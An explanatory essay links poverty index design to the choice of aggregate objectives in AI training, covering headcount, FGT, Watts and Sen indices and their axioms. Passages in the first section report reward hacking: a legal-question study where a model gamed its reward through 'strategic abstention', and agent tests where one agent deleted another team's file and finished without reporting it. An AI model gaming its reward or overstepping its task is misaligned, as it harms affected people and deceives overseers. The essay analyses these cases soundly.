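# What poverty index design teaches about choosing aggregate objectives for AI

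## What is a poverty index, and what does it share with an AI system's objective?

A poverty index is a number that summarises how much poverty there is in a population. Statisticians compute it from surveys of what a sample of households earn or consume. Governments and international bodies use it to compare countries, track changes over time and set targets. The best-known index is the poverty rate, the share of people whose income falls below some minimum. Since the late 1960s economists have proposed many alternatives, mostly because the poverty rate doesn't measure how poor the poor are.

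The people who train AI systems must design a similar number. A system in training attempts many thousands of separate tasks, and its developers have to decide how to combine the results into the single score that training is meant to raise. That decision shapes what the system becomes good at. Similarly, when a government tries to lower a poverty index, which families it helps depends partly on how the index adds up their poverty.

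### Deciding who is poor, then adding them up

In the early 1970s, economists argued mostly about where to draw the poverty line, as Foster, Greer and Thorbecke recall in *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures*, a retrospective on their indices. Amartya Sen turned attention to how to measure poverty once the line is drawn, in a 1976 article republished in Spanish as *Un enfoque ordinal para medir la pobreza* (1998). He pointed out that measuring poverty involves two separate problems, which he called identification (who are the poor?) and aggregation (how do their conditions combine into one measure?) in *Issues in the Measurement of Poverty* (1981).

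Identification usually means choosing a poverty line, the income or consumption level below which statisticians count a person as poor. The best known is the World Bank's international line, which the Bank raised in June 2025 from $2.15 to $3.00 per person per day. These amounts are in "international dollars", which economists adjust for local prices so that one buys roughly the same amount everywhere. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains how staff set the new line. They converted the official national lines of 23 low-income countries into international dollars, took the median, which was Burkina Faso's $3.04, and rounded it to the nearest ten cents.

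So the line depends on what the governments of poor countries think a person needs, plus some conventions about medians and rounding. In *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*, an August 2026 World Bank post, three of the Bank's economists accept that any line is somewhat arbitrary. Income is also only a stand-in for what people mean by poverty. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of someone who earns well above the line but needs kidney dialysis.

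For aggregation, the usual method is to count. The headcount ratio is the number of people below the line divided by the whole population:

H = q / n

If five people live on $1, $2, $2.90, $6 and $20 a day and the poverty line is $3, three of them are poor and H is 60%. H stays at 60% even if the poorest person loses half her income. Sen called the ratio very crude because the number of poor people can stay constant while their shortfalls grow sharply. Other indices do measure the depth of poverty.

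Indices that count deeper poverty more heavily have not displaced the headcount. Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, searched EconLit, a database of economics research, and found 40,832 documents that mention the poverty rate or headcount. Only 473 mention the squared poverty gap and 47 the Watts index, the two most common of these indices. In documents from the big development banks, the counts were 26,730, 681 and 52 respectively. Kraay and colleagues attribute the difference largely to simplicity. "The number of poor people" needs no explanation, whereas the Watts index is measured in logarithms. Harold Watts, who devised that index, said in 1969 that the headcount has "little but its simplicity to recommend it".

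Simplicity matters a lot in a public promise. In 2015, the member states of the United Nations adopted Sustainable Development Goal 1.1, which commits them to eradicating extreme poverty everywhere by 2030, and its official indicator is a headcount ratio. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) reproduces the target's original wording, which still sets the line at $1.25 a day, although the statisticians now apply $3.00. Using the newer line, the World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people, 10.1% of the world's population, were in extreme poverty in 2024, and projects 9.8% for 2026.

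The rate was 43% in 1990, so the headcount shows an enormous improvement, but it does not measure how poor the people below the line are. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, average consumption worldwide rose by about 70% between 1990 and 2026, while average consumption among people in extreme poverty rose by only 10%, to about $1.95 a day. The group changed as people climbed out of extreme poverty, so the 10% figure does not prove that any particular family's consumption stood still.

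### When someone has to move the number

An aggregate objective is a single number that combines results for many people, tasks or criteria, and that somebody has told a system to raise or lower. An optimiser is anything that searches for actions that improve the number, such as a ministry that has promised to halve the poverty rate or the algorithm that trains a language model.

Korinek and Balwit (2022) observe in *Aligned with Whom?* that developers program many modern AI systems directly to maximise a specific objective function. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a language model writes answers to a problem, a grading procedure scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over thousands of problems. In the simplest case, the aggregate objective is the average score.

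The grade is usually a proxy for what the developer cares about, which is too complex to measure directly. A suite of software tests stands in for whether a program does what its users need, and a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer, stands in for human judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a proxy misspecified when it ranks outputs differently from the developers' real objective. The headcount is misspecified in this sense for anyone who thinks that the five people above are worse off after the poorest loses half her income, since it ranks the two situations as equal.

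A flawed proxy need not cause harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a single score can perfectly represent the ordering a particular task needs. Harm requires both an error in the score and an optimiser capable of exploiting it, though the optimiser needs no representation of the error. If a training procedure keeps the outputs that score well, outputs that score well by mistake become more common along with the good ones, and a mistake that was rare at the start can come to dominate.

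This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI researchers call it reward hacking when optimisation raises the proxy but makes the real result worse. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a reward model's score and true preference usually rise together at first, but with stronger optimisation the score may keep rising while true preference levels off or falls.

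In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a language model on legal questions with a reward that responded to surface features of competent legal writing. On 84 questions held back from training, those features became more common and the model's true accuracy fell. The title describes the behaviour as "strategic abstention", because the model gained reward for sounding competent without committing itself to an answer. The effect was weakest on a task about consumer contracts, where the prompts already contained so much legal language that abstaining earned little extra reward. The researchers had also built a diagnostic score to detect this kind of behaviour, but training distorted that too. They concluded that the model "optimised correctly for the wrong objective". With only 84 questions, the study is better evidence that the effect occurs than of how large it usually is.

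### Five kinds of exploit

An exploit improves an objective's value without serving the objective's intended purpose, and may damage that purpose. Poverty measurement and AI training share at least five kinds of exploit, which need different remedies.

The most innocent way to lower a poverty index is to choose whom to help. An agency with a fixed budget can lower the index more by helping some people than others. Under a headcount target, the cheapest people to help are those just below the poverty line, as *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) notes. Nobody lies or breaks a rule, and the money reaches poor people, though they may not be the people the policy's supporters had in mind. A training algorithm can likewise concentrate its improvements on whichever tasks raise the average most easily.

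An agency can also change who is counted. The first footnote in Sen's article quotes Friedrich Engels on the New Poor Law, the English reform of 1834 that restricted public relief. Engels wrote that there had been three to four million paupers before the law and that only one million appeared afterwards. The rest were still poor but no longer counted. Similarly, a developer who drops the hardest problems from a test set raises the average score without improving the model.

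Moving the standard means changing the threshold while the population stays the same. When the World Bank adopted the $3.00 line, along with new price data and new surveys, its estimate of extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million people to 838 million. The Bank remarked that such changes do not alter anyone's day-to-day reality. The revision put the Bank's own goal of 3% or less by 2030 further out of reach, so it was not an exploit, but it shows how much room a government would have to lower its poverty count by changing the standard. In AI training, the equivalents are a lower pass mark and a more lenient grader.

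A total can also hide harm to individuals. If a programme lifts two people over the poverty line and pushes a third below it, the headcount falls by one and the programme looks like a success. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports an AI example from tests by the safety firm Gray Swan. An agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent did well as measured by space freed, because that figure did not include the other team's loss.

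The last kind is corrupting the measurement, which makes the data false even if the formula is sound. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* argues against using consumption surveys to decide who gets a transfer, partly because families would then have a reason to under-report what they consume. Even honest changes in measurement can change the figures substantially. India's newer survey asks about the past seven days for perishable food and the past year for some rare purchases, where the older method asked about the past 30 days for everything. With the new Indian data, the World Bank's 2025 update lowered its estimate of poverty in South Asia by 45 million people, even though the poverty line had gone up. An AI agent can corrupt its measurement more directly, by tampering with the program that scores it.

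In its tests, Gray Swan counts that kind of tampering as reward hacking, along with shortcuts that undermine the goal and actions that cross a boundary. Faisal reports rates of 0.8% of scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws a common conclusion from earlier studies, that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. That seems right about the gap, but judging by the difference between the two rates, how often an agent exploits it evidently depends a great deal on the agent.

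Weighting people differently addresses only some of these exploits. If a designer gives the poorest more weight, an agency gains more by helping them, and the index includes some losses that a plain count leaves out. But weights can't account for people missing from the survey or correct false answers.

### Limits of the comparison

Economists designed poverty indices to describe poverty. The World Bank says that its international line is for tracking global progress and comparing countries, and that national lines are far more appropriate for targeting programmes at the poorest. It would be unfair to criticise a descriptive statistic for working badly when used for another purpose. Developers write training objectives in order to optimise them, so it is fair to criticise an objective that gives bad results when optimised. The distinction has become less clear in practice, though, since the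 same international line now defines a UN target and the Bank's own goal.

Part of the case for giving more weight to poorer people is moral. Sen argued that this weighting can rest on fairness between people, without assuming that an extra dollar produces more well-being for the poor than for the rich. That argument doesn't apply to a programming problem that a model keeps failing, because a task is not a person who can be treated unfairly. A developer may still have good reasons to favour the hardest tasks, such as the needs of users who depend on them, but must justify that choice separately. The moral argument applies in full when an AI objective adds up people's interests.

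A training algorithm also searches more thoroughly than a ministry does. A ministry considers a handful of policies a year, and its officials usually know what the target was for and may refuse to abuse it. They also know very little about the people they are supposed to help. According to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, the surveys behind poverty estimates typically cover between 0.001% and 0.01% of a country's population, so a government trying to game the headcount could not easily find the families just under the poverty line. A training algorithm gets a score for every graded answer and makes thousands of adjustments. Korinek and Balwit warn that a system may optimise one subgoal at the expense of others, and that guarding against this matters more as systems become more powerful. A flaw that a ministry might never find in a poverty index can therefore be serious in a training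 objective.

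## Why does a headcount target favour the people nearest the line?

Suppose five people have incomes of 2, 4, 7, 9 and 15, and the poverty line is 10. Four of the five are poor, so the headcount ratio is 0.8. A ministry has 4 units of income to give away and has promised to lower the ratio as far as it can.

The person with 9 needs 1 to reach the line, and the person with 7 needs 3. Helping those two uses the whole budget and lowers the headcount ratio from 0.8 to 0.4. By its own measure the ministry has halved poverty, though the people with 2 and 4 have received nothing. No other allocation lowers the ratio as much. If the ministry gives all the money to the poorest person, her income triples but the ratio stays at 0.8.

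| What the ministry does | Incomes afterwards | Headcount ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2, 4, 7, 9, 15 | 0.8 |
| Lifts the two people nearest the line | 2, 4, 10, 10, 15 | 0.4 |
| Gives all 4 to the poorest person | 6, 4, 7, 9, 15 | 0.8 |
| Raises the two poorest to the same level | 5, 5, 7, 9, 15 | 0.8 |
| Spends nothing, but moves 1 from the poorest person to the person with 9 | 1, 4, 7, 10, 15 | 0.6 |

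The last row is worrying because the poorest person has lost half her income while measured poverty has fallen by a quarter. The ministry could go further and take everything from the poorest person and 2 from the next, which is just enough to bring the people with 7 and 9 up to the line. The incomes would then be 0, 2, 10, 10 and 15, and the ratio would be 0.4, the same as with the budget of 4 but at no cost to the treasury. A government is unlikely to announce such a policy, but it could get a similar effect by cutting a benefit for people with no earnings to pay for a top-up to low wages.

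Spending too little to lift anyone across the line also does not reduce the headcount. If the budget were 3, the ministry could lift the person with 9 and would have 2 left over, which is not enough to lift anybody else. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank book, has a similar example. Four people with $80, $100, $800 and $1,000 live below a line of $1,100, and the policy-maker has $1,000 to spend. Lifting the two nearest the line costs $400. The other $600 could multiply the income of either remaining person several times over, but it would not get them to $1,100, so the policy-maker has no incentive to spend it on them. In *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy with an Egalitarian Constraint*, Subramanian (2004) explicitly assumes that if an extra rupee doesn't reduce the chosen measure, the government spends it on something else, such as infrastructure.

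### Weights and prices

A welfare weight is the amount by which an objective improves when one person gains one small unit of income. Under the headcount, an extra cent for the person with 2, 4 or 7 has a weight of zero. An extra cent for the person with 9 also has a weight of zero, unless it is the last cent of the 1 she needs to reach the line. The headcount improves only when someone reaches the line, so no other gain in income has any weight.

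A headcount has no weights to compare, so a ministry that wants to lower it can only compare costs. It costs 1 to get the person with 9 across the line, and 3, 6 and 8 for the others. The ministry starts with whoever is cheapest to get across, so the bias towards people near the line comes from the cost of helping them.

A headcount target stops favouring the near-poor when it costs the same to lift anyone over the poverty line. Subramanian (2004), in *Some Simple Analytics of Poverty Redress through Direct Income Transfers*, considers public works jobs whose wage replaces whatever the worker earned before. Getting anyone up to a line of 10 then costs 10, however poor they were to begin with. In Subramanian's example, the budget covers a fifth of the poor, and choosing any fifth lowers the headcount equally, so the poorest still get no priority.

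The same paper quotes a dispute about the Employment Guarantee Scheme, a works programme in the Indian state of Maharashtra. In 1980, two critics found that 90% of its workers were still below the poverty line and concluded that wages should go up. The economist Kaushik Basu replied that, for a fixed budget, a lower wage lets more needy people take part. Someone who wanted to minimise the headcount, he wrote, would take a stock of food and "heap it on people" until as many as possible had crossed the line. Most people's moral instinct would be to spread the food over the poorest, even if nobody crossed. The 90% figure counts as a failure only if crossing the line is all that matters.

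### All to the top or all to the bottom

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, worked out the best use of a budget under several indices. Their policy-maker has a sum T, which somebody has already raised, and knows every poor person's income y. The problem is to choose the transfers t that make the poverty index P as low as possible:

minimise P(y₁ + t₁, …, y_q + t_q), subject to t₁ + … + t_q ≤ T and every tᵢ ≥ 0

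No real ministry has such complete information, but the assumption isolates the effect of the index.

Most of their results concern the FGT family, named after Foster, Greer and Thorbecke. An FGT index takes each poor person's shortfall as a fraction of the line z, raises it to a power α, and averages over the whole population of n people, with the non-poor counted as zero:

P_α = (1/n) × the sum of ((z − yᵢ)/z)^α over the poor

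With α = 0, every poor person counts as 1, so the index is the headcount ratio. With α = 1, it is the poverty gap index, which is the average shortfall. With α = 2, it is the squared poverty gap.

Bourguignon and Fields proved that the whole budget should go to the richest of the poor for any α below 1, and to the poorest for any α above 1. At exactly 1, the index falls by the same amount whoever receives the money, as long as nobody ends up above the line. In the five-person example, the shortfalls add up to 18, and a budget of 4 reduces them to 14 however it is divided.

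Who gets the money depends on how one person's contribution to the index falls as her income rises. When α is above 1, the contribution falls steeply at very low incomes and flattens out towards the line, so the next unit of money always reduces the index most at the bottom. The ministry gives to the poorest person until she catches up with the second poorest, then raises the two together until they reach the third. In the example, this produces incomes of 5, 5, 7 and 9. When α is between 0 and 1, the contribution falls most steeply just below the line. The next unit then reduces the index most when it goes to the poor person nearest the line, and a further unit for the same person reduces it even more. The ministry therefore raises one person to the line before starting on another. In either case, it has no reason to divide its money between the poorest people and those nearest the line.

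The index that Sen proposed in his 1976 article behaves differently. Sen combined the headcount ratio H with I, the average shortfall of the poor as a fraction of the line, and G, the Gini coefficient of the poor. The Gini is a standard measure of inequality that is zero when everyone has the same income:

S = H[I + (1 − I)G]

Bourguignon and Fields show with an example that the best policy under the Sen index can be to split the budget between the poorest and those nearest the poverty line. Ten people in a population of 100 live below a line of $20. One has $0.10, eight have $10 and one has $19.90, which gives an index of 0.0589. The budget is $10.10. Giving all of it to the poorest lowers the index to 0.0494, and using it to lift the two people nearest the line out of poverty lowers it to 0.0493. The best option is to spend ten cents lifting the person with $19.90 to the line and give the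 remaining $10 to the poorest, which lowers the index to 0.0450.

Those ten cents alone lower the index to about 0.0544, a third of the total improvement for 1% of the money. Lifting someone over the line lowers the Sen index by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero however close she was, whereas the squared gap barely changes if her shortfall was tiny. The next crossing would cost $10, so from then on the money does more good at the bottom. Bourguignon and Fields found the same pattern when they assumed that poor people's incomes were spread evenly between zero and the line. In their model, a small budget should go entirely to people near the line, and the share for the poorest grows as the budget grows.

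A poverty index can also fall when a transfer from the poorest person lifts someone else to the line. Esposito and Lambert, in *A fourth 'I' of poverty*, describe six people with incomes of $4, $7, $8, $9, $20 and $30 and a line of $10. If the poorest gives $1 to the person with $9, the squared gap rises but the Sen index falls, even though Sen designed it to take account of inequality among the poor.

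In the 1990 model, the policy-maker cannot take money from the poorest to lift others out of poverty, because no tᵢ may be negative. Bourguignon and Fields point out that without this restriction, such transfers would reduce the headcount even more. So only the restriction, not the index, protects the poorest in their model.

In the paper on egalitarian constraints, Subramanian studies a stricter rule, that a poorer person may never receive a smaller transfer than a less poor one. In the five-person example, the ministry then can't give 1 to the person with 9 unless it gives at least 1 to everyone poorer, which uses the whole budget of 4. The ministry is still minimising the headcount, but every poor person now gets 1. Incomes become 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15, and the headcount ratio falls to 0.6 instead of 0.4.

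### The case for a loss at the line

There is a serious argument that the jump at the poverty line describes something real, and so may not be a defect. The argument goes back to Adam Smith, who wrote that a respectable day-labourer in most of Europe would be "ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt". A man who can't quite afford the shirt still goes without it and bears all of the shame. Sen took up the example in his work on capabilities, the things a person is actually able to do or be. On this view, escaping poverty means becoming able to do things that other people take for granted, such as appearing in public without disgrace, and a person either can or cannot do them.

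Fields and Bourguignon (1997) built this argument into an index in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*. They distinguish between the loss from being poor and the loss from being poorer. The headcount measures only the first, and the FGT indices with α above 1 measure only the second. They argue that both losses are real. Below some income, a person cannot perform a basic function of physical or social life, for example because her diet is too poor to keep her healthy in the long run, or because other people shun her for her clothes.

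They also point to a standard model of household spending in which well-being depends on how much a family consumes above a minimum of each good. The model doesn't cover families who can't afford the minimum, so they argue that there is no reason to assume someone a penny short is almost exactly as well off as someone who has just enough. Lewis and Ulph had made a similar case in 1988. As *Poverty, Inequality and Redistribution under Lexicographic Social Welfare* explains, they imagined a good called "inclusion" that people can get only by buying a basket of things costing at least the poverty line. Nobody can buy part of it, so well-being drops suddenly when income falls below the line.

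The 1997 index adds a fixed loss δ for each poor person to an FGT index with α above 1:

P = δH + P_α

A person with no income has a depth loss of 1, so δ = 0.1 means that being poor at all counts a tenth as much as that depth loss. Fields and Bourguignon let users of the index choose δ.

With this index, the best allocation depends on the budget. If there are always some people only just below the line, a small budget should go entirely to them. Above a critical budget, the policy-maker should split the money between those nearest the line and the very poorest, leaving out the people in between. Fields and Bourguignon proved that, among indices that add up separate losses of this kind, only those with a jump at the line can make a split optimal. Without a jump, the last penny needed to bring someone up to the line would always do more good if it went to a poorer person.

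The five-person example shows how much depends on δ. With α = 2 and a budget of 4, the best policy is as follows:

- If δ is below 0.095, all the money goes to the two poorest, whose incomes rise to 5 each.
- If δ is between 0.095 and 0.305, the ministry lifts the person with 9 and uses the remaining 3 to raise the two poorest to 4.5 each.
- If δ is above 0.305, the ministry lifts the people with 7 and 9, exactly as it would under a headcount target.

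The middle policy seems to me the one that most people would find reasonable, though that impression is no argument for any particular δ.

Because of the jump, the index can also show a reduction in poverty when money is taken from the poorest. In the five-person example, moving 1 from the person with 2 to the person with 9 raises the giver's depth loss by 0.17 and lowers the receiver's loss by 0.01 + δ, so the index falls whenever δ is above 0.16. Esposito and Lambert showed that any transfer that gets someone over the line lowers the index if δ is 1 or more, however poor the giver, and that no such transfer does if δ is small enough. For these five people, δ would have to be below 0.06, which is also too small to change how the ministry spends its budget.

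Critics such as Watts reject the jump altogether. He wrote in 1968 that "poverty is not really a discrete condition", since nobody sheds its afflictions on crossing a particular line. The linen shirt example supports a jump for one good at one price. But people need many things, whose prices vary between places and families, so the sudden losses need not all fall at the income statisticians chose as the line. They are unlikely to fall at the World Bank's line, which is a rounded median of national lines.

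Martin Ravallion objected to jumps on moral grounds in 1994, arguing that anyone who believes the poorest should always come first has to rule them out. With a fixed loss at the line, a person close enough to it will always take priority over someone close to starvation, because the cost of lifting her over the line shrinks towards zero and the gain does not. *Poverty, Inequality and Redistribution under Lexicographic Social Welfare* keeps the jump but avoids this result by having the policy-maker apply two criteria in strict order. Money goes to the poorest until a measure of inequality reaches a level that society finds acceptable, and only then can it go to lifting people near the line. Someone still has to choose that level, as with δ.

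The headcount is also simple to explain and easy to audit, whether or not the jump is real. An auditor only needs to know whether each household in the sample is poor, whereas the squared gap requires an accurate income for every poor household. If a surveyor records the poorest person's income as 3 instead of 2, the headcount ratio is still right. But if the surveyor overstates the income of the person with 9 by the same amount, the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6 even though nobody is better off.

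## What properties did economists ask of a better index?

Before proposing a formula, Sen set two requirements for any poverty index. Under his monotonicity axiom, the index should rise when someone below the poverty line loses income. Under his transfer axiom, it should also rise when income moves from someone below the line to anyone richer. The headcount ratio fails both, because it ignores changes in income among people who stay below the line. The total shortfall of the poor, which the US Social Security Administration was using at the time, satisfies the monotonicity axiom but not the transfer axiom.

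Other economists proposed further requirements and judged each new index by the ones it met. After two decades, there were enough requirements for Zheng (1997) to write a forty-page survey, *Aggregate Poverty Measures*. Each requirement rules out certain ways of improving the number. The table lists eight requirements, with one exploit that each blocks and one that it leaves open.

| Property | What it requires | Exploit it blocks | Exploit it leaves open |
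|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | The index rises when a poor person loses income | Letting the poor get poorer at no cost to the score | Helping whichever poor people are easiest to reach |
| Transfer principle | The index rises when income moves from a poorer person to a less poor one | Taking from the poorest to lift someone over the line | Taking from people who stay above the line |
| Transfer sensitivity | A transfer between two poor people matters more the poorer they both are | Offsetting harm at the bottom with an equal transfer higher up | Offsetting it with a larger one |
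| Continuity | A tiny change in income changes the index only slightly | Earning a large reward for someone's last cent below the line | Reclassifying many people at once by moving the line |
| Focus | Incomes above the line have no effect | Hiding poverty behind the gains of the rich | Impoverishing the non-poor down to the line |
| Anonymity | The index stays the same if two people swap incomes | Giving a favoured group's poverty more weight | Making one person poor while another escapes |
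| Replication invariance | The index stays the same if the population gains an exact copy of everyone | Changing the score through population size alone | Adding people who aren't poor |
| Subgroup consistency | With group sizes fixed, the total rises if poverty rises in one group and falls in none | Reporting national progress when no region has made any | Trading one region's poverty against another's |

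Every index in this section satisfies focus, anonymity and replication invariance, and each of these properties makes the index ignore something. Foster and colleagues give the example of sub-Saharan Africa, where the share of people living on less than $1.25 a day fell from 53.4% in 1981 to 50.9% in 2005, while the number of poor people rose from 212 million to 388 million. A replication-invariant index with the same poverty line can record that as progress, though people who work with the poor may well disagree.

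### The formulas and their weights

The main alternatives to the headcount are the Watts index, the Sen index and the FGT family, which includes the gap index (α = 1) and the squared gap (α = 2). Deep poverty counts for more as α rises, because someone with twice the shortfall adds 2^α times as much to the FGT index, or four times as much when α = 2. As α grows without limit, only the condition of the poorest person matters.

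The Watts index measures how far each poor person's income yᵢ is from the line z in proportional terms, and averages the results over the whole population of n people:

W = (1/n) × the sum of ln(z/yᵢ) over the poor

Each time a poor person's income halves, her contribution to the index rises by about 0.69. This contribution has no upper limit, so a recorded income of zero makes the whole index infinite.

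Sen's formula, S = H[I + (1 − I)G], looks like a blend of three statistics, but he derived it by attaching weights to people's shortfalls. He ranked the poor and gave each shortfall a weight equal to the number of poor people at least as well off as the person concerned. With four poor people, the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Sen took the idea from Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century theorist of voting who turned rankings into scores in the same way. He also noted that subtracting a half from every weight makes the formula above exact for a population of any size:

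S = (2/(qnz)) × the sum of (q − i + ½)(z − yᵢ), numbering the q poor people from the poorest upwards

These formulas imply different welfare weights. Take the five people from the previous section, with incomes of 2, 4, 7, 9 and 15 and a line of 10. Under the gap index, a small gain counts equally for all four poor people. Under the squared gap, each poor person's weight is proportional to their shortfall, so an extra cent for the person with 2 counts eight times as much as one for the person with 9. Under the Watts index, the weight is proportional to 1 divided by income, so the cent counts 4.5 times as much. Under the Sen index, it counts seven times as much, as long as nobody changes rank or crosses the line.

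The ministry in that example had a budget of 4. It could lift the two people nearest the line out of poverty, or raise the two poorest to 5 each.

| What the ministry does | Headcount | Gap | Squared gap | Watts | Sen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Lifts the two people nearest the line | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Raises the two poorest to 5 each | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

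The gap index falls by the same amount whether money goes to the poorest or to those nearest the line, so a ministry that minimises it will still help people near the line first if they are slightly easier to find or reach. The squared gap and the Watts index fall much further when the money goes to the poorest. The Sen index falls further when the money goes to those nearest the line, even though the weights in its formula favour the poorest.

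### Which index has which property

| Property | Headcount | Gap | Squared gap | Watts | Sen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer principle | No | No | Yes | Yes | Only if nobody crosses the line |
| Transfer sensitivity | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Focus, anonymity, replication invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
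| Subgroup consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An index in the FGT family satisfies monotonicity only if α > 0, the transfer principle only if α > 1, and transfer sensitivity only if α > 2. The headcount (α = 0) therefore fails all three, the gap index (α = 1) satisfies only monotonicity, and the squared gap (α = 2) satisfies monotonicity and the transfer principle but not transfer sensitivity.

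In the five-person example, the squared gap gives a transfer between the two poorest people the same weight as one between the two nearest the line. The incomes in each pair are 2 apart. If the person with 4 gives 1 to the person with 2, they end up with 3 each, and the squared gap falls from 0.220 to 0.216. It falls by the same amount if the person with 9 gives 1 to the person with 7. A ministry could undo the first transfer, make the second, and leave the index where it was. The transfer between the two poorest counts about seven times as much as the other under the Watts index, and 3.5 times as much with α = 3.

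*A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains why someone might want this property. Ten dollars makes a large difference between two people who have $80 and $100, and hardly any between two who have $800 and $1,000. The Sen index lacks the property because its weights depend on rank, so the weights of two neighbours in the ranking differ by one step, whatever their position and however poor they are. Kakwani (1980) proposed a more general version of Sen's index for this reason in *On a Class of Poverty Measures*.

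Transfer sensitivity matters less than the transfer principle for most purposes. An index that satisfies only the transfer principle still falls whenever the ministry moves money from a less poor person to a poorer one. The lack of transfer sensitivity matters only when a policy harms some people and helps others, and somebody uses the index to decide whether the exchange was worthwhile.

### How the Sen index can reward a transfer from the poorest

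Sen wrote in 1976 that his index meets both of the requirements he started from, but it meets the transfer axiom only if the number of poor people stays the same. In Esposito and Lambert's example, six people have incomes of $4, $7, $8, $9, $20 and $30, and the poverty line is $10. Transferring $1 from the poorest person to the person with $9 lifts the recipient to the line. This raises the squared gap from 0.083 to 0.103 but lowers the Sen index from 0.267 to 0.256.

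The poor are $12 short of the line in total both before and after the transfer, so the fall must come from the weights. The next table shows each person's shortfall, as a fraction of the line, multiplied by their rank weight. The weights are scaled to average 1.

| Person | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|
| Has $4, then $3 | 0.6 × 1.75 = 1.05 | 0.7 × 1.67 = 1.17 |
| Has $7 throughout | 0.3 × 1.25 = 0.375 | 0.3 × 1.00 = 0.30 |
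| Has $8 throughout | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.07 |
| Has $9, then $10 | 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 | 0 |
| Total, divided by 6 people | 0.267 | 0.256 |

The poorest person's contribution goes up, as it should. The contribution of the person who escapes poverty falls by only 0.025, which would not be enough to make up for it. The rest of the reduction, about 0.16, comes from the people with $7 and $8, whose incomes haven't changed at all. They count for less because one fewer poor person is better off than they are. (Sen counted people exactly on the line as poor. With that convention the transfer must be a cent larger, and the index still falls.)

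Sen recognized that his weights behaved oddly, since a poor person's weight drops if someone better off becomes poorer than she is, even if her own income stays the same. In later work he asked only for a weaker transfer axiom, which applies when the number of poor people doesn't change. He argued that having fewer poor people might sometimes compensate for greater hardship among those who remain poor.

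Not everyone wants an index to meet the full transfer principle. Atkinson (1987), in *On the Measurement of Poverty*, observes that the principle may be irrelevant to people who regard a minimum income as a basic right, since they care about how many people are denied that right. This argument could justify a lower index when one fewer person is poor, but it is a weak defence of the Sen index because most of the reduction in the example comes from bystanders who are still denied the right.

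By 1979, Dominique Thon had proposed fixing this by ranking each poor person within the whole population instead of among the poor alone. When someone crosses the poverty line, everyone poorer than her then keeps the same rank and weight. In the six-person example, Thon's version rises by about 5% after the transfer, as the transfer principle requires.

Esposito and Lambert use a second transfer to question the idea that these indices measure inequality among the poor. Among the same six people, the person with $7 gives $2 to the person with $8 and $1 to the person with $9. The incomes become $4, $4, $10, $10, $20 and $30. Two people are now poor instead of four, and the total shortfall is still $12. The two poor people have the same income, so there is no longer any inequality among the poor, yet the squared gap rises from 0.083 to 0.120.

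They conclude that the squared gap expresses priority for the worse off and has little to do with equality as such. It rises because somebody who had $7 now has $4. The distinction matters when choosing an objective because an optimiser can reduce inequality within a group by pushing people out of it or by making everyone in it equally badly off. Giving more weight to larger shortfalls doesn't reward either method, because each person's contribution to the index depends only on her own income.

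The choice of index can reverse a policy decision. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives the example of a government deciding whether to raise or lower the price of rice in a country where many growers are just below the poverty line and many buyers are far below it. A higher price lifts some growers out of poverty but makes the poorest buyers poorer. The headcount probably falls, while the squared gap, the Watts index and an index built on Thon's ranking all rise. The government will therefore tend to raise the price if it follows the headcount, but not if it follows any of the other three.

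### Adding up regions

Governments usually want to know both how much poverty there is and where it is. When Sudhir Anand studied poverty in Malaysia in 1977, he used the Sen index for the national figure but had to return to the headcount to break poverty down by group, because the national Sen index is not a weighted average of the groups' indices. The FGT indices arose from a similar problem. Thorbecke was advising on Kenya's development plan in the late 1970s and needed to know which regions and kinds of household were short of food. He and his student Greer started from the squared gap, and Foster, who was working on the theory of inequality, joined them.

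An index is decomposable if the national figure is the average of the regional figures, weighted by population. The FGT and Watts indices have this property because they are averages of individual contributions. In the five-person example, suppose that the people with 2 and 9 live in the north and the other three in the south. The squared gap is 0.325 in the north and 0.15 in the south. Two-fifths of the first plus three-fifths of the second is 0.22, the national figure. By this measure, the north has 40% of the country's people and 59% of its poverty.

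Subgroup consistency is a weaker requirement. If one region's poverty figure changes and the others do not, the national figure must move in the same direction as that region's. The Sen index can fail even this. Suppose a country has four people, all below a poverty line of 10. Incomes in the east change from 1 and 7 to 3 and 4, while incomes in the west stay at 8 and 9. The Sen index falls from 0.75 to 0.675 in the east and stays at 0.175 in the west, but the national index rises from 0.531 to 0.538.

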